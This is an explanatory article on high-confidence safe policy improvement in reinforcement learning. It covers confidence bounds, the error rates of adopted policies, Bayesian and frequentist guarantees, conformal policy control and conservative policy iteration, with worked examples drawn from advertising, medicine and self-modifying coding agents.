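# High-confidence safe policy improvement: accepting changes on statistical evidence instead of proof

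## The decision to adopt a new policy

High-confidence safe policy improvement is a set of reinforcement learning methods for deciding when a learning system may change its own behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A system using these methods adopts a new policy only when recorded data give strong evidence that it performs at least as well as a stated standard, usually the performance of the current policy. The user sets the largest chance of error to tolerate.

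Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calls a learning method safe if it guarantees with high confidence that every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. Improvement is measured by the rewards, so a method can be safe in this narrow sense even if the rewards don't capture what people want.

### A website that chooses advertisements

In one of Thomas's test cases, software decides which advertisement to show each visitor to a large company's website, which receives hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. Thomas trained a simulator on records from such a site, which made it possible to check the true quality of any policy.

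On each visit the software receives the *state*, ten numbers that summarise what the site knows about the visitor. It then shows an advertisement from one of two classes, and that choice is the *action*. The *reward* is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A policy for this site might show the first class with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.3 to one kind of visitor, and reverse these probabilities for another kind. The policy now in use is the *baseline policy*.

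A *trajectory* is the record of one run: states, actions and rewards in order. Here a run is the history of one visitor, up to ten visits, since few people came back more often than that. The *return* is the total reward in the run, usually with later rewards counted for less. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the run has $T$ steps, the return is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t ,$$

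where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A visitor who clicks on the third and seventh visits produces a return of 2 when $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the same visitor produces $0.9^2 + 0.9^6 \approx 1.34$. Thomas set $\gamma$ to 1, so that a late click counted as much as an early one.

Returns depend heavily on luck. Most visitors never click under any policy, so one visitor's return is almost no evidence about the policy that produced it. The right measure of a policy $\pi$ is its *performance*, written $\rho(\pi)$, which is the expected return, or average over all possible runs. In the simulator, choosing between the two classes at random gives 0.0027 clicks per visit. Thomas's baseline policy gives about 0.0043, and a better policy found by a standard learning algorithm gives about 0.0050. Over ten visits, these rates give performances of roughly 0.027, 0.043 and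 0.050 clicks per visitor.

The usual mathematical model for this problem is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of the starting states, and rules that give the probabilities of the next state and the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Ten numbers about a visitor may well leave out something that matters, such as irritation at having seen the same advertisement all week. Thomas therefore proves his results for a more general model, in which the system observes only part of the true state. Both models also assume that the rules stay the same from one run to the next. The learning algorithm is not given the probabilities and has to learn about them from trajectories.

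### Why good results on old data are not enough

Suppose an algorithm uses last month's logs to propose a policy that it estimates would earn more clicks. The estimate can mislead in at least two ways.

The logs record what happened when the baseline chose the advertisements. If the baseline rarely showed the second class of advertisement to some kind of visitor, the logs contain few examples of how those visitors respond to it. The estimated performance of a new policy that constantly shows it to them then depends on those few examples. Estimating one policy's performance from trajectories that other policies produced is called off-policy evaluation, and Thomas warns that its estimates tend to have high variance.

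Searching over many policies also makes it more likely that the chosen one is overestimated. If twenty policies all have a true click rate equal to the baseline's 0.0043, and each is measured on its own 1,000 visits, each should collect about four clicks. The chance that at least one collects eight or more, and so looks nearly twice as good as it is, exceeds three in four. An algorithm that picks the best-looking policy will pick that one. Real searches cover far more than twenty policies. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe this problem in their own method. When there are few trajectories, the search finds a policy that is predicted to perform exceptionally well and easily pass a later check, but the policy then fails the check.

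Systems that rewrite their own software face a similar problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, scores each new version on programming tasks and favours high scorers as parents of further versions. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the public logs. In the main run on one benchmark, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The measured change in score averaged 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Scoring an unchanged agent twice could produce a spread of up to about 3.3 points, so a version that scores three points higher may be no better. The best score in that run rose from 20 to 50 per cent, but in simulations where the true effect of edits averaged zero, selection alone produced a median best score of 51 per cent. The best score can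 therefore rise even when edits do as much harm as good, so a rise gives little reason to trust the next edit.

The obvious way to evaluate a new policy is to run it for a while and count the outcomes. For advertisements the risk is often acceptable, since a trial over 100,000 visits would lose about 160 clicks if the new policy turned out no better than random choice. A trial can do more harm in Thomas's motivating case, a disease that sometimes kills. Doctors already follow some treatment policy, an analysis of past cases suggests another, and trying it out means treating patients with it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) adds cases where a trial is slow or hard to reverse. In crop management and clinical tests, the outcome may take several years to appear. Software on many independent devices may be hard to patch quickly,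 so a bad update can stay in effect for a long time.

### The demand for proof

The strictest rule is to adopt a change only after proving that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes searching further, so the comparison includes every alternative that the search might find later. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, and the utility function that defines success. They can in principle handle uncertainty, because the axioms can include probability theory, utility can be an expected value, and the environment can follow an unknown distribution from a known set. A Gödel machine running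 the website could prove a theorem about expected clicks without predicting what any single visitor will do.

The model and the proof are hard to obtain, although some proofs are easy. Schmidhuber's example of an easy one is doubling the speed of a subroutine when switching uses almost no resources. Zhang and colleagues give a much harder case. An extra testing tool seems likely to help a coding agent, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, and the effect depends on how the underlying model was trained. Nobody has axioms that describe this effect, or how people respond to advertisements. The theorem must also cover the later rewrites that the present one makes possible, a requirement that *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) calls "extremely hard indeed". A Gödel machine must skip any real improvement that it cannot prove within its axioms, time and memory.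 In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify the same practical problem and replace the proof of each change with a statistical certificate.

### Evidence with a stated chance of error

The statistical alternative asks the user for two numbers. One is the standard $\rho_-$, the lowest performance that the user will accept from a new policy. The other is the error probability $\delta$, the largest chance of a false acceptance that the user allows. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh require of a safe algorithm that

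$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } \rho(\pi) < \rho_-\big) \le \delta .$$

In their experiments, $\rho_-$ was an estimate of the baseline's performance and $\delta$ was 0.05. The algorithm returns either a new policy or *No Solution Found*, in which case the baseline stays. *No Solution Found* means that there was not enough evidence that the candidate was good enough. The candidate may still be an improvement, but with too few trajectories to detect it. An algorithm that always returned *No Solution Found* would meet the requirement, which is why Wu and colleagues insist on judging the risk of error together with the chance of accepting useful changes.

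The working tool is the *lower confidence bound*: a number computed from data that lies below the true performance with probability at least $1-\delta$. A coin shows how it works. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $p$. Toss it $n$ times, independently, and let $\bar{X}$ be the share of heads. The share will miss $p$ by some amount, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits how often it overshoots by much:

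$$\Pr\left( p \;\ge\; \bar{X} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \right) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The lower bound is the expression to the right of the inner inequality sign. The probability is over the tosses, since $p$ is fixed. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 tosses, the square root is 0.122, so 60 heads give a lower bound of 0.478, which is below 0.5. At this confidence level, 60 heads in 100 tosses therefore do not establish that the coin favours heads. With 1,000 tosses, the square root falls to 0.039, and 600 heads give a lower bound of 0.561, which is enough to establish it.

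Narrowing the margin takes far more data than raising the confidence level. Cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tosses, while lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 with the same number of tosses widens the margin by only about a quarter.

A click is also a yes-or-no outcome, but a rare one. The better advertising policy beats the baseline by about 0.00064 clicks per visit. If visits under that policy were independent, the Chernoff–Hoeffding margin would shrink to that size only after about 3.7 million visits. The formula assumes only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so it allows for far more variation than rare clicks show. A rough calculation that uses the variance of the clicks and treats their average as normally distributed gives about 33,000 visits. The choice of inequality can therefore determine whether it is practical to collect enough data for a guarantee.

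The user adopts a candidate policy if the lower bound on its value reaches the standard. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) distinguishes this from ordinary prediction, since a high predicted value alone is not sufficient and the user wants a bound that is correct at a confidence level chosen beforehand. For several competing candidates, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a typical procedure, which is to take the candidate with the highest lower bound and keep the current policy if no bound exceeds the current policy's value. However, each bound holds at level $1-\delta$ only by itself, and the highest of many can exceed its candidate's true value by chance with probability greater than $\delta$.

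### Three routes to a guarantee

An algorithm can limit the size of a policy change by moving only part of the way towards its proposal. If the baseline shows the first class of advertisement to some visitors with probability 0.70 and the proposal would never show it, a step of one tenth brings the probability to 0.63. An estimate made under the old policy remains useful for a new one when the two lead to similar states, and *Safe Policy Iteration* notes that similar policies do. The best-known method of this kind is conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Its guarantee requires a lot of data in practice. On a small grid of squares, Thomas and colleagues found that a single policy change required more trajectories than their plots could show. In large problems, the algorithm must also approximate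 the values of states instead of storing each one, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of the method had kept its step-by-step guarantee under such approximation.

This method lets the new policy differ from the baseline policy by any amount. The algorithm sets aside some of the trajectories recorded under the baseline, uses the rest to choose one candidate policy, and then computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the trajectories it set aside. To correct for the baseline having produced the data, the calculation gives more weight to trajectories that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. The bound becomes loose when the candidate favours actions that the baseline seldom took.

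Laroche and colleagues keep the old behaviour where data are thin. Their algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state of the data. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Elsewhere, the algorithm can choose new probabilities to improve on the baseline. If the site showed the second class to a certain kind of visitor only four times in the logs, the new policy shows it to such visitors exactly as often as before, however well those four cases turned out.

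## What the confidence level promises

Setting $\delta$ to 0.05 limits how often the whole procedure goes wrong. If the algorithm returns a new policy, the guarantee doesn't imply that this policy has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

In lecture slides from 2017, Thomas writes the returned policy as $a(D)$, where $D$ is the recorded data and $a$ is the algorithm, to show that the randomness in the guarantee comes from the data. Another month's visitors would have produced other trajectories, and the algorithm might then have chosen a different policy or none. The performance of any particular policy is fixed but unknown. If the algorithm ran on many independent months of logs from the same site, it would return a policy below the standard in at most 5 per cent of them. A policy returned from one actual month's logs either meets the standard or falls short of it. Thomas and colleagues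 sometimes call a single policy safe, but they add that this describes our belief about the policy given the data, not the policy itself.

*Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies the idea to buses that can leave their fixed route to collect passengers, and treats safety in this sense as a guarantee against regression. This description is good if "regression" means a fall in average performance and "guarantee" refers to the procedure.

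### How many adopted policies are bad

Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate policies, each on fresh data, and 900 of them fall short of the standard. If each bad candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 45 pass. If each good candidate has a 50 per cent chance, about 50 pass. The company adopts about 95 policies, and about 45 of them, or 47 per cent, are bad, even though no bad candidate had more than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

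In general, let $b$ be the share of candidates that are bad and $w$ the power, the probability that a real improvement passes. If bad candidates pass with probability $\delta$, the share of bad policies among those adopted is

$$\frac{b\,\delta}{b\,\delta + (1-b)\,w} .$$

If only half of the candidates are bad, the share of accepted changes that are bad falls from 47 to 9 per cent. If 90 per cent are bad and the power is 0.1, that share rises to 82 per cent. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 would reduce the original 47 per cent to 15, but only if the company also collected enough extra data to keep the power at 0.5. A high share of bad candidates is plausible, since edits to a coding agent broke almost as many tasks as they fixed in the logs that He examined.

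The calculation assumes that bad candidates pass as often as the guarantee allows, but candidates far below the standard pass less often. In a simulation where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, Thomas and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5 per cent and saw error rates below 0.6 per cent. In their grid and advertising experiments, they saw no errors. So 47 per cent is pessimistic for a typical search, but the guarantee allows it.

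A system can meet the guarantee trivially by rejecting every proposal, and Wu and colleagues measured how much performance this loses. In their experiment on numerical integration, the system could change how finely it divided the range of each of 36 test functions, and it received 40 proposals in each of 2,000 trials. Rejecting every proposal produced no false acceptances and left the system solving 47 per cent of the tasks. Requiring a statistical certificate also produced no false acceptances, and the system solved 78 per cent. A third rule accepted any proposal that looked better on eight sampled tasks. It made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 per cent of trials, but the system still solved 76 per cent of the tasks because the rule also accepted useful changes.

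How much data does good power take? For paired comparisons, in which the old and new versions attempt the same task and the difference in score lies between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\mu$ is the true gain and $\beta$ is the probability of missing it. Detecting a gain of 0.1 with $\delta = 0.05$ and a power of 80 per cent takes about 1,800 comparisons. Detecting half that gain takes four times as many. A different test, limited to 512 comparisons, detected a gain of 0.1 only 29 per cent of the time. With that power, if 90 per cent of the candidates are bad, up to 61 per cent of the adopted policies could be bad.

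### A better average can hide a disaster

The guarantee covers a policy's performance, which is its average reward over all possible runs. Thomas's slides compare two policies. The first earns a billion with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing. The second earns 999 or 1,000 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 1,000 compared with 999.5, so switching from the second to the first counts as an improvement, even though almost every run then earns nothing.

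A higher average can also hide a rare, severe loss. Suppose a new treatment policy gains one unit for nearly every patient and loses 100,000 units for one patient in a million. The rare loss lowers the average by only 0.1, so the policy still gains about 0.9 units per patient on average. An algorithm that adopts it has made no error under the definition. Wu and colleagues therefore list catastrophic losses among the things their certificate does not bound.

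A user can instead make the disaster itself the quantity to test. Score a run 1 if it avoids the disaster and 0 if it doesn't, and the expected score is the probability of avoiding it. The difficulty is then the amount of data. If a failure has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To certify at 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below one in a million, the user needs

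$$(1-10^{-6})^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

trials without a single failure. A test that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7 million. A website with 300,000 visitors a day could run three million trials in ten days, but only by serving the untested policy to everyone. A hospital couldn't do it at all. A useful rule of thumb is that $n$ trials without a failure show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

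Other methods change the goal. García and Fernández (2015) survey criteria that account for the variance of the return, its worst outcome or the probability of reaching an error state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a guarantee of safety, which the performance guarantee alone does not provide. The user states which situations are unsafe, and a "shield" built from the data restricts the new policy's actions so that, with high probability, it is safe as well as an improvement. In the paper's experiments, the shielded version did better on average and in the worst cases, particularly with little data.

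Laroche and colleagues report a common statistic, the mean performance over the worst 1 per cent of runs. Each of their 100,000 runs consists of generating a dataset, training a policy on it and computing that policy's expected return, so the statistic describes policies trained on unlucky data. It does not measure rare disasters, and a policy that scores well on it may still harm one patient in a thousand.

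### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" only if its guarantee holds however the user sets its tuning parameters and assumes only that the environment fits the general model described earlier, with its fixed rules. A *semi-safe* algorithm also relies on an assumption that is false but reasonable. Student's t-test, for example, assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples. The bootstrap resamples the data many times to estimate how much the average varies, and assumes that estimate is correct.

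To compare the methods, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of the reweighted returns in off-policy evaluation. They computed 95 per cent lower bounds on the mean in 100,000 trials and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean. A safe bound should do so in at most 5 per cent of trials. Their own bound never did, so it was looser than necessary. The t-test erred less than 5 per cent of the time on small samples and approached 5 per cent on large ones. The bootstrap stayed close to 5 per cent throughout. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) offer all three methods for advertising systems but warn that the error rates of the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed $\delta$.

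The t-test's error rate can far exceed $\delta$ when the long tail consists of rare, large losses. A policy that loses 20,000 in one run in 10,000 and earns 1 in all the others has an average return of about −1, while the baseline earns 0. In 1,000 trial runs of this policy, the chance of seeing no loss is 90 per cent. The returns are then all 1, the measured variation is zero, and the t-test gives a lower bound of 1. The user therefore adopts a harmful policy with probability 0.9, at a nominal $\delta$ of 0.05. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound avoids this mistake because it uses the full range of possible returns, which here gives a margin of 774. But with that margin, a policy that earned 1 every time would need about 600 million runs before the bound showed that it beat the baseline.

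Thomas and colleagues defend semi-safe methods by arguing that real environments change. If the rules drift from month to month, the error from assuming a normal distribution may be small compared with the error from assuming fixed rules. This argument is fair for a website, where the return lies between 0 and 10 clicks and samples are large. It is much weaker where the loss from one rare run can exceed the gains from thousands of ordinary runs.

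### The baseline or a fixed number

Thomas's slides define the standard as either the current policy's performance or a minimum that the user chooses. In practice, the distinction can be unclear because nobody knows the current policy's performance exactly. If a user estimates it and enters the estimate as $\rho_-$, the guarantee is relative to that estimate, not to the policy's true performance.

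On the advertising site, an estimate from 10,000 visits has a standard error of about 0.00065 clicks per visit, as large as the gap between the baseline and the better policy. If the estimate of the baseline comes out one standard error low, at 0.0036, a policy with a true rate of 0.0039 meets the standard even though it earns fewer clicks than the baseline, whose true rate is 0.0043. The user can avoid this by computing an upper bound on the baseline's performance and a lower bound on the candidate's, each with error probability $\delta/2$, and adopting the candidate only if its lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's upper bound. This takes more data than a test against a fixed number.

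A fixed number is useful when, for example, a hospital has a minimum standard that any treatment policy must meet, however well the current one performs. A company that wants a clear gain can set $\rho_-$ above the baseline, and one that would accept slightly fewer clicks for a simpler system can set it below.

### Chance in the data or chance in the model

The guarantee so far is *frequentist*: the world is fixed and the data could have come out differently. A *Bayesian* guarantee reverses this. The user begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might work, and updates it with the data. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied a criterion of this kind, the *percentile criterion*. In the form that Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust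 MDPs*, use, it selects a policy $\pi$ and the highest possible number $y$ such that

$$\Pr_{M \sim \text{posterior}}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $M$ is a possible model of the environment, the posterior is the distribution over models after updating on the data, and $\rho(\pi, M)$ is the policy's performance if $M$ is true. The data are now fixed and the model is uncertain. With $\delta = 0.5$ the criterion maximises the median performance, and with $\delta = 0$ it maximises the worst-case performance.

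Many users think they already have this kind of statement. In the company's case, someone who knew that 90 per cent of candidates were bad, and knew nothing about this one except that it had passed, would put the chance that it is bad at 47 per cent and reject it.

The answer depends on the prior, so two correct calculations from the same data can disagree. For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100, if every value of $p$ was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95 per cent probability that $p$ exceeds about 0.52, so the coin probably favours heads. Someone whose prior was as firm as if they had already seen 1,000 tosses split evenly would put the same bound at about 0.48.

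A frequentist bound needs no prior, but Behzadian and colleagues warn that it may need an excessive amount of data. They compute both Bayesian and frequentist bounds by collecting a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$, then choosing the policy whose worst performance within the set is highest. In a simulated pole-balancing task, their best Bayesian version guaranteed 88 per cent of the return that the average model predicted, and their best frequentist version guaranteed 31 per cent. They approximate because optimising the percentile criterion exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Delage and Mannor used a different approximation, and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that it comes close to the best policy given enough observations.

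Laroche and colleagues start from a version of the criterion that compares the new policy with the baseline:

$$\Pr_{M \sim \text{posterior}}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $\zeta$ is a small loss that the user tolerates. Both policies face the same model each time, so a model in which every policy does badly doesn't count against the new one. They describe their own bounds as Bayesian and those from reweighted trajectories as frequentist. Two algorithms that both advertise 95 per cent confidence may therefore be making different claims.

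### A limit on the expected loss

Conformal methods use past cases, called calibration data, to set how cautious a system should be, and many of them limit an average instead of a probability. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply this to policy changes. Their loss might record whether an answer to a medical question is false, or whether a laboratory can't make a proposed protein. The user chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the expected loss and supplies an old policy $\pi_0$ that already respects it. For an optimised policy $\pi$, the method deploys

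$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big),$$

so that, before rescaling, no action is more than $\beta$ times as likely as under the old policy. The method starts with a small $\beta$, which keeps the behaviour close to the old policy, and raises it in steps. At each step it estimates the loss from the calibration data, with a worst-case allowance for the next case, and it stops before the estimate passes $\alpha$. The theorem then limits the expected loss to $\alpha$ plus a term that grows with how much the chosen $\beta$ would shift if one data point changed.

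That expectation averages over the calibration data as well as new cases, so it can hide a high error rate for some calibration samples. Suppose that nine calibration samples in ten lead to a policy that errs on 1 per cent of cases, and the tenth leads to one that errs on 41 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, so the procedure satisfies $\alpha = 0.05$, but one deployment in ten errs about eight times as often as the limit.

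Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, raise this objection to the earlier method. They aim instead for

$$\Pr(\text{expected loss of the deployed policy} > \alpha) \le \delta ,$$

although they prove it only in the limit of many rounds of data. Prinster and colleagues regard the average as the natural guarantee for deployment across a population. That seems right for an organisation that makes many small deployments and can absorb a bad one. For a single deployment that is hard to reverse, the user has only one calibration sample, and the objection of Guo and colleagues carries more weight.

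Neither guarantee implies the other at the same settings. If the expected loss is at most 0.05, Markov's inequality still allows a 10 per cent chance that the deployed policy errs on at least half of all cases. If the loss exceeds 0.05 with probability at most 0.05, the average loss over deployments can be as high as 0.0975, because the bad deployments may err on every case. The high-probability version also tends to be more cautious. In the medical test, Prinster and colleagues found that, at the same target for false claims, a method with a high-probability guarantee discarded more true claims than one that limits the average.

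### A certificate compared with a proof

A proof of improvement and a statistical certificate both depend on assumptions. Schmidhuber's program derives its proofs from axioms about its hardware and environment, and if an axiom is false, a proved improvement may do harm. The certificate assumes that trajectories are independent and that the rules stay fixed. A statement proved from true axioms is true, but the certificate's conclusion can be false even when its assumptions hold, with probability up to $\delta$, because the sample may have been lucky.

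The certificate also supports a narrower claim than a Gödel machine's proof does. Wu and colleagues compare two versions of a system on a chosen evaluation score, whereas a Gödel machine must compare adopting the new version now with continuing to search.

Sampling error is the easier part of the difference to reduce. Under the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a billion takes about seven times as much data for the same margin. A website could collect that much, but the same system would log the extra visits and the reward would still count clicks, so the added data would not correct a faulty log or a reward that measures the wrong thing.

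## Conservative policy iteration: guaranteeing improvement by limiting the change

Conservative policy iteration relies partly on proof and partly on statistical evidence. A theorem shows that a small enough step towards a proposed policy improves performance if one measurable quantity is positive. The algorithm estimates this quantity from trajectories, with a stated chance of error. It was designed to fix a flaw in policy iteration, an older algorithm that can make a policy worse when its estimates are slightly wrong.

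### How a small error can ruin a policy

Policy iteration, which Howard published in 1960, alternates between two steps. The first evaluates the current policy $\pi$ by computing the *value* $V_\pi(s)$ of each state $s$, which is the expected return of a run that starts there. It also computes the *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected return if the system starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. The second step is a *greedy* update, which makes the new policy take the action with the highest action value in every state. With exact values, no state's value falls, and in a finite problem the algorithm reaches an optimal policy after finitely many updates.

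In large problems the values are only estimates. Kakade and Langford multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, which turns a value into a weighted average of the rewards per step, between 0 and the largest possible reward $R$. If the estimated values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_V$ in any state, the greedy policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$V_{\pi'}(s) \;\ge\; V_\pi(s) - \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_V}{1-\gamma}.$$

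With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss can be 18 times the error, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it can be 198 times.

Losses of nearly this size occur in very simple problems. Suppose a robot can stay in a first room, for a reward of 0.33 per step, or move to a second room. Moving gives a reward of 0.5, as does every later step in the second room. The current policy moves, so both rooms have a true value of 0.5. The estimates are 0.51 for the first room and 0.49 for the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying appears to be worth $0.1 \times 0.33 + 0.9 \times 0.51 = 0.492$, and moving appears to be worth $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.49 = 0.491$. The greedy policy therefore stays at every step, and estimation errors of 0.01 have reduced the true value of the first room by 0.17, from 0.5 to 0.33.

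The greedy update is also abrupt, since a tiny change in an estimate can move an action's probability from 0 to 1. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, approximate policy iteration typically improves fast at first and then gets stuck or oscillates between policies.

As with the advertising logs, the estimates are least accurate in states where the old policy gathered little data, so a greedy update may change behaviour there because of estimation errors. Changes in other states may then send the system to those states often. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem: a safe update needs accurate values in the states that the next policy will visit, but nobody can collect data from that policy before choosing it.

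### The policy advantage

The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which it beats the current policy's usual behaviour in that state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s).$$

To compare whole policies, Kakade and Langford average the advantages over states. Let runs start from a distribution $\mu$ over states, and let $d_{\pi,\mu}(s)$ be the share of time that $\pi$ then spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The *policy advantage* of a proposal $\pi'$ is

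$$\mathbb{A} = \sum_s d_{\pi,\mu}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

The policy advantage is positive if the proposal tends to choose better actions than the current policy in the states that the current policy visits. The system can estimate it while mostly following the current policy.

A proposal with a positive policy advantage can still be worse than the current policy, because it may lead to other states. Suppose the current policy stays in one state and earns 0 per step. The proposal takes an action there that earns 1 but leads permanently to a second state, where the current policy would earn 0 per step and the proposal loses 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy advantage is 0.1, because the current policy visits only the first state, where the proposal's action has a positive advantage. Adopting the proposal in full changes performance from 0 to $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$.

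### The mixture update and its bound

Kakade and Langford's algorithm adopts only a fraction $\alpha$ of the proposal:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

At each step, the system in effect follows the proposal with probability $\alpha$ and the current policy otherwise. In the two-state example, $\alpha = 0.05$ raises performance from 0 to about 0.019. The system still eventually collects the reward of 1, and in the second state it takes the losing action only one time in twenty. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.11 makes the new policy worse than the current one.

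Write $\rho_\mu(\pi)$ for performance when runs start from $\mu$. In each state, average the advantages of the actions that the proposal would take, and let $\varepsilon_A$ be the largest size of this average in any state, whether positive or negative. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\rho_\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \rho_\mu(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\,\varepsilon_A}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

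The proof starts from the *performance difference lemma*, which holds for any two policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$:

$$\rho_\mu(\tilde\pi) - \rho_\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\tilde\pi,\mu}(s)\sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

We can derive the lemma by following $\tilde\pi$ and, at every step, adding and subtracting the current state's value under $\pi$. The sum of rewards then becomes the starting state's value under $\pi$ plus a discounted sum of advantages. The lemma is exact, but it weights the advantages by how often the new policy visits each state, whereas the policy advantage weights them by how often the old policy does.

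A mixture keeps the two sets of visits close. The probability that every choice before step $t$ came from the old policy is $(1-\alpha)^t$. In that case, the state at step $t$ has the same distribution as under the old policy, so the proposal's choices have their expected advantage. Otherwise, the system may be in any state, and the proof allows for a shortfall of up to $2\varepsilon_A$. This loss requires two choices from the proposal, an earlier one that leads to an unfamiliar state and a later one that does harm there. For small $\alpha$, the penalty is therefore proportional to $\alpha^2$, while the gain is proportional to $\alpha$. If the policy advantage is positive, a small enough step must improve performance.

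*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) gives a two-state problem in which the bound holds with equality for every $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, as it does in the example with the losing second state. A better guarantee would therefore need more information about the problem than $\mathbb{A}$, $\varepsilon_A$ and $\gamma$.

In practice $\varepsilon_A$ is unknown, because it depends on the worst state. Replacing it with $R$ and simplifying gives a usable rule:

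$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R}, \qquad \rho_\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \rho_\mu(\pi) \ge \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the step is $\alpha = 0.0025$ and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. If the current policy takes an action with probability 0.70 and the proposal never takes it, the new policy would still take it with probability 0.698. The full bound would also allow only small steps. It turns negative at a step of about 0.006 if $\varepsilon_A$ is 1, and at about 0.037 if $\varepsilon_A$ is only 0.2.

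### The algorithm and its appetite for data

The full algorithm needs a source of proposals, which Kakade and Langford call a greedy policy chooser. Given the current policy, the chooser returns a proposal whose policy advantage is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Obtain a proposal $\pi'$ from the chooser.
2. Run trajectories to estimate its policy advantage, with an error of at most $\varepsilon/3$. Call the estimate $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$.
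3. If $\hat{\mathbb{A}} < 2\varepsilon/3$, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, mix in the proposal with $\alpha = (1-\gamma)(\hat{\mathbb{A}} - \varepsilon/3)/(4R)$ and go back to step 1.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update improves $\rho_\mu$, and the algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ calls to the chooser. The algorithm stops once the estimated policy advantage falls below $2\varepsilon/3$, so any update it makes has a true policy advantage of at least $\varepsilon/3$ and gains at least $(\varepsilon/3)^2/(8R) = \varepsilon^2/(72R)$. Performance cannot exceed $R$, so there can be at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ such gains.

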